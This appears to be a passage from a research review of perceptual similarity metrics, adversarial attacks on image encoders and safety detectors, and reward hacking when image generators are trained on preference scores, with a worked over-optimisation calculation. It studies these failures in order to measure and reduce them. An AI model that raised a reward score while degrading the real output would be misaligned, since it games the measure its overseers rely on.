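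Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried to repair LPIPS with adversarial training. Each training step finds a small change that makes the distance give the wrong answer, then adjusts the weights to correct it. Averaged over six kinds of distortion, a change of up to 8 grey levels to one of the two versions lowered LPIPS's agreement with raters from 69.8% to 59.9%. R-LPIPS's agreement fell less, from 69.2% to 62.4%. According to the paper's formula, training adjusts only the channel weights and the small network that predicts people's choices, which may be too little to correct the underlying features.

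Later tests with a stronger search suggest that even this gain overstates the protection. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed the reference image by at most 4 grey levels, and R-LPIPS's agreement on BAPPS fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. They also enlarged the patches first, which gives an attacker more pixels to change, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

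### DreamSim and a guarantee

DreamSim matches people's judgments of whole images better than LPIPS does, but it is easy to mislead. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of a change as the square root of its summed squared pixel differences, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 lowered DreamSim's agreement with the NIGHTS votes from 96.2% to 46.3%, and a change of size 2 lowered it to 0.9%. A change of size 0.5 is about a third of a grey level per colour value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

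They also searched directly for changes of size 1 that moved DreamSim's code as far as possible. Across 500 photographs, the average distance between an image and its altered copy rose to about 0.6, a distance that can also separate pictures of plainly different things.

Their replacement, LipSim, is a new network that first learns to imitate DreamSim's codes on ImageNet and then trains on the NIGHTS votes. Its layers are built so that the code can never move farther than the image does. In general, if a change $\delta$ to the image moves the code by at most $L\|\delta\|$, $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and LipSim keeps it at 1.

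This limit gives a guarantee for each triplet. Let $M$ be the margin by which the variation people chose is closer to the reference. With codes of length one, changing the reference can reduce the margin by at most $L\|\delta\|\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two variations. The answer therefore can't flip as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M}{L\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|}.$$

If the margin is 0.1 and the codes of the two variations are 0.5 apart, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer.

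The formula also shows why human fine-tuning could help or hurt. Training on the votes makes answers harder to flip by increasing $M$, but without a limit it may also increase $L$, which has the opposite effect.

LipSim was much more robust to attack than DreamSim, agreeing with people 82.9% of the time under attacks of size 0.5 and 72.2% under attacks of size 2. But without an attack it agreed with people only 85.6% of the time, more than 10 points below DreamSim. In a classification test based on nearest neighbours, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 85.3%.

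A certified score counts only answers that are both correct and guaranteed. Training for a larger margin raised these scores and lowered ordinary agreement.

| Margin in training | Ordinary agreement | Certified, size 0.14 | Certified, size 0.28 | Certified, size 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

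The guarantees cover only very small changes, but unlike attack results, they don't depend on how well anyone searched for an attack. For changes of size 3, Ghazanfari and colleagues measured 61.8% agreement for LipSim, while Croce and colleagues later measured 46.6% and 53.1% for two fine-tuned versions.

### The same encoder before and after

To test whether human judgments make an encoder easier to exploit, researchers need to attack the same encoder before and after fine-tuning, with the same limit on how much the attack can change the input. Croce and colleagues did this for similarity judgments, although their main aim was to build better robust distances.

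They started with CLIP and DINO and made a robust version of each, without human judgments. Training searched for small changes to ImageNet photographs that moved the code, then adjusted the encoder to keep the code near its original position:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E_x\max_{\delta}\ \|f_{\text{orig}}(x)-f(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

They then fine-tuned the ordinary and robust versions on NIGHTS with LoRA, using ordinary images. The table shows how often each version agrees with the NIGHTS votes. The attack changes the reference image by at most 4 grey levels.

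| Encoder | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 94.5% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 95.3% | 74.3% | 85.6% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 95.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuning on human judgments made neither robust encoder easier to fool on this task. For robust CLIP, the share of correct answers that survived the attack rose from 82% to 90%, so the higher scores under attack don't come only from starting with more correct answers.

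The comparison is uninformative for the ordinary encoders. CLIP fails completely before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could have made it considerably more fragile without changing the score. A smaller attack would avoid this problem. The LipSim study used smaller attacks, but only on encoders already fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

Croce and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the encoder rely on a few features that suit the task, and that robust training had already made those features hard to disturb. If so, the first premise is right, but relying on fewer features helps the encoder because an attacker has fewer useful patterns to work with. The second premise also holds for encoders without human labels, since CLIP was just as open to attack after its pretraining on captions.

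The benefit doesn't extend to every task. The next table shows how the same fine-tuning changes robust CLIP's scores. In the recognition tests, the encoder labels an image by its nearest neighbour in a labeled set, and the attack can change pixels by up to 8 grey levels instead of 4. The landmark scores measure how well the encoder ranks photographs of the same building.

| Task | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
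|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS judgments | 74.0% | 74.9% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| Recognising explicit images | 92.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Recognising firearms | 98.0% | 97.0% | 92.4% | 68.4% |
| Finding Paris landmarks | 64.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| Finding Oxford landmarks | 42.2 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 33.4 |

The firearms result is the clearest case of human fine-tuning making an encoder easier to exploit. Without an attack, the encoder recognised firearms almost as well as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the damage. This is probably because each NIGHTS judgment compares images from a single prompt, so training does little to keep the encoder's representations of firearms far from those of harmless objects. A second robust CLIP, whose robust training had used class labels, also got worse on the firearms test, from 87.4% to 70.0%.

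Training on similarity judgments made encoders more robust on the distinctions people had been asked to make and sometimes less robust on others. Training a tokenizer on judgments about pose and colour could therefore make the identity of a face easier to disturb, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Do stable features match people better?

Perhaps people use the stable features, since a feature that flips when an image changes invisibly would be useless to them. Results from the robust encoders support this. Robust training used no human judgments, yet it raised CLIP's agreement with the NIGHTS votes from 87.2% to 90.6% and with BAPPS from 68.2% to 74.0%. Croce and colleagues found an improvement in every architecture they tested, although DINO gained only 0.7 points on NIGHTS.

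This shows that making an encoder more stable can bring it closer to human judgments. The reverse doesn't always hold, since DreamSim was brought closer to human judgments without becoming stable. Making CLIP robust also lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.8% to 62.6%.

Most of these attacks make the encoder give different codes to two images that look the same. An autoencoder trained to minimize the distance between codes would exploit the opposite error, producing a copy that looks wrong but has nearly the right code. Croce and colleagues tested something close to this by adjusting a grey image until its code matched a photograph's.

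With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, yet its average cosine similarity to the photograph was 0.99 under CLIP and 0.07 under DINO, which had no part in the search. With robust CLIP, the search recovered the subject, its colours and even small details such as text, and DINO's similarity rose to 0.43. A robust encoder's code can evidently hold small details that people notice, and an optimiser has fewer ways to match that code without reproducing them. The test didn't include the encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

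### When a generator chases the score

Training a generator on a reward model's score can change its pictures in any way that raises the score, including ways that people can easily see. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and over-optimisation for cases where the score improves while the pictures get worse.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a generator was trained with HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising but image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) uses a reward model made from a diffusion model, and training against it for long enough put people into pictures where they didn't belong and made the style drift toward animation. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that using a single score encourages such failures, because a generator can raise the score by changing brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring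 the prompt.

A small calculation shows how a score that is roughly right can still lead a generator astray. Let $f$ be the quality of the face and $n$ the saturation, measured from the level people like best. People judge a picture by $q=f-n^2/2$. The reward model has learned $r=f+an$, because slightly more vivid pictures happened to win in its training data. Training maximizes

$$r-\frac{f^2+n^2}{2\tau},$$

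where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and a larger $\tau$ means stronger optimisation. The solution is $f=\tau$ and $n=a\tau$, which gives

$$r=(1+a^2)\,\tau,\qquad q=\tau-\tfrac12a^2\tau^2.$$

The score rises without limit, while quality peaks at $\tau=1/a^2$ and then falls. With $a=0.5$, quality peaks at $\tau=4$, and by $\tau=8$ the pictures are no better than at the start, although the score has reached 10.

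The original comparisons could hardly have revealed the problem. If saturation varied by only 0.1 in the training pictures, people's dislike of it changed their judgment by 0.005, a difference easily lost in disagreements between raters. At $\tau=8$, saturation has reached 4 and lowers quality by 8. For preference scores, then, the third premise is right that optimisation moves pictures to places where the labels provided almost no information.

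Early stopping and stronger penalties both amount to choosing a smaller $\tau$. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that such penalties delayed reward hacking, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping doesn't remove the causes of reward hacking. In the calculation, too, a smaller $\tau$ leaves $a$ unchanged.

The optimiser can contribute as well. *Pref-GRPO* examines GRPO, a training method that generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each score $r_i$ into

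$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 give the same three values as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so training treats a meaningless difference as a large one. HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than those of another reward model, UnifiedReward, and reward hacking began earlier with HPSv2. When the researchers used comparisons between images in place of separate scores, the generator kept its original style and didn't collapse.

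### The missing comparison for preferences

None of this shows that training on preferences made the underlying encoder easier to exploit. Testing this would require optimising the same generator against the encoder before and after preference training, and no published study seems to have done so with people judging the results.

PickScore, which *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) still uses, and the public CLIP-H model it was tuned from are a suitable pair to compare. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to the necessary design. It trains the generator Janus-Pro separately on PickScore, HPS and several other rewards, but the untuned CLIP isn't among the rewards it lists. ReNO compared CLIP with HPS, but it measured changes in apparent race instead of quality.

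Training for the same number of steps might not put equal pressure on the two scores, because they have different scales and one could move the generator much farther than the other. Researchers could instead compare generators that have moved equally far from the original, and ask people which pictures are better without saying which score was used for each. Training on CLIP's score might well cause visible damage sooner, since CLIP was never trained to recognise a good picture. Plotting human-rated quality against distance from the original would show how much each score helps before it starts to do harm.

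The comparison would be simpler for tokenizers, because each copy has an original. Researchers could train one autoencoder to minimize an encoder's distance between copy and original before the encoder is fine-tuned on human judgments, train another using the same encoder's distance after fine-tuning, and then ask people which copies are more faithful.

### Updating, ensembles and fresh labels

An optimiser can search a fixed encoder for mistakes indefinitely. Updating the encoder during the search can help, as it did for robust CLIP against changes that people can't see. Such changes require no new human judgments, because an image that looks the same should keep the same code. The encoder does need a fixed target, such as its original codes. If it were trained only to bring altered copies close to their originals, it could reduce every distance to zero by giving all images the same code.

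A combination of encoders can be easier to attack than some of its components. DreamSim combines three encoders, and under adversarial changes of size 0.5 it agreed with people 46.3% of the time. Tested separately, its fine-tuned DINO and OpenCLIP components agreed 81.9% and 72.3% of the time, and its CLIP component 29.9%. An attacker can concentrate on the component whose output is easiest to change.

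Combining detectors can work if one of them is robust and any of them can reject an image. Croce and colleagues combined robust CLIP with an existing detector of explicit images, and rejected an image if either flagged it. Under attacks aimed at each detector separately, the pair caught 91.0% of explicit images, compared with 82.8% for robust CLIP and 28.2% for the existing detector. But without an attack, the pair accepted 89.6% of harmless images, compared with 98.2% for the existing detector alone.

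Averaging reward models, like averaging raters, reduces only the errors they don't share. If four models had independent errors in $a$, each typically about 0.5, their average would typically be off by about 0.25, and quality would peak at $\tau=16$ instead of 4.

New labels can correct a shared mistake, provided people judge pictures from the generator that is exploiting it. When raters compare a normal picture with an over-saturated one, their choices show the dislike that the original comparisons missed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on about 5 million votes, collected up to June 2026, on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training it randomly varies brightness, contrast and saturation and adds noise, so that the score depends less on them. In the calculation, this would bring $a$ closer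 to zero, but it could also make the model ignore colour errors that people mind.

The researchers still add a separate penalty for the reward hacking they observed. They also separately reward requested content and penalise unwanted additions, because the preference score doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt. A tokenizer trained on preferences would probably need a similar safeguard, such as a face or text recogniser that checks each copy against its original.
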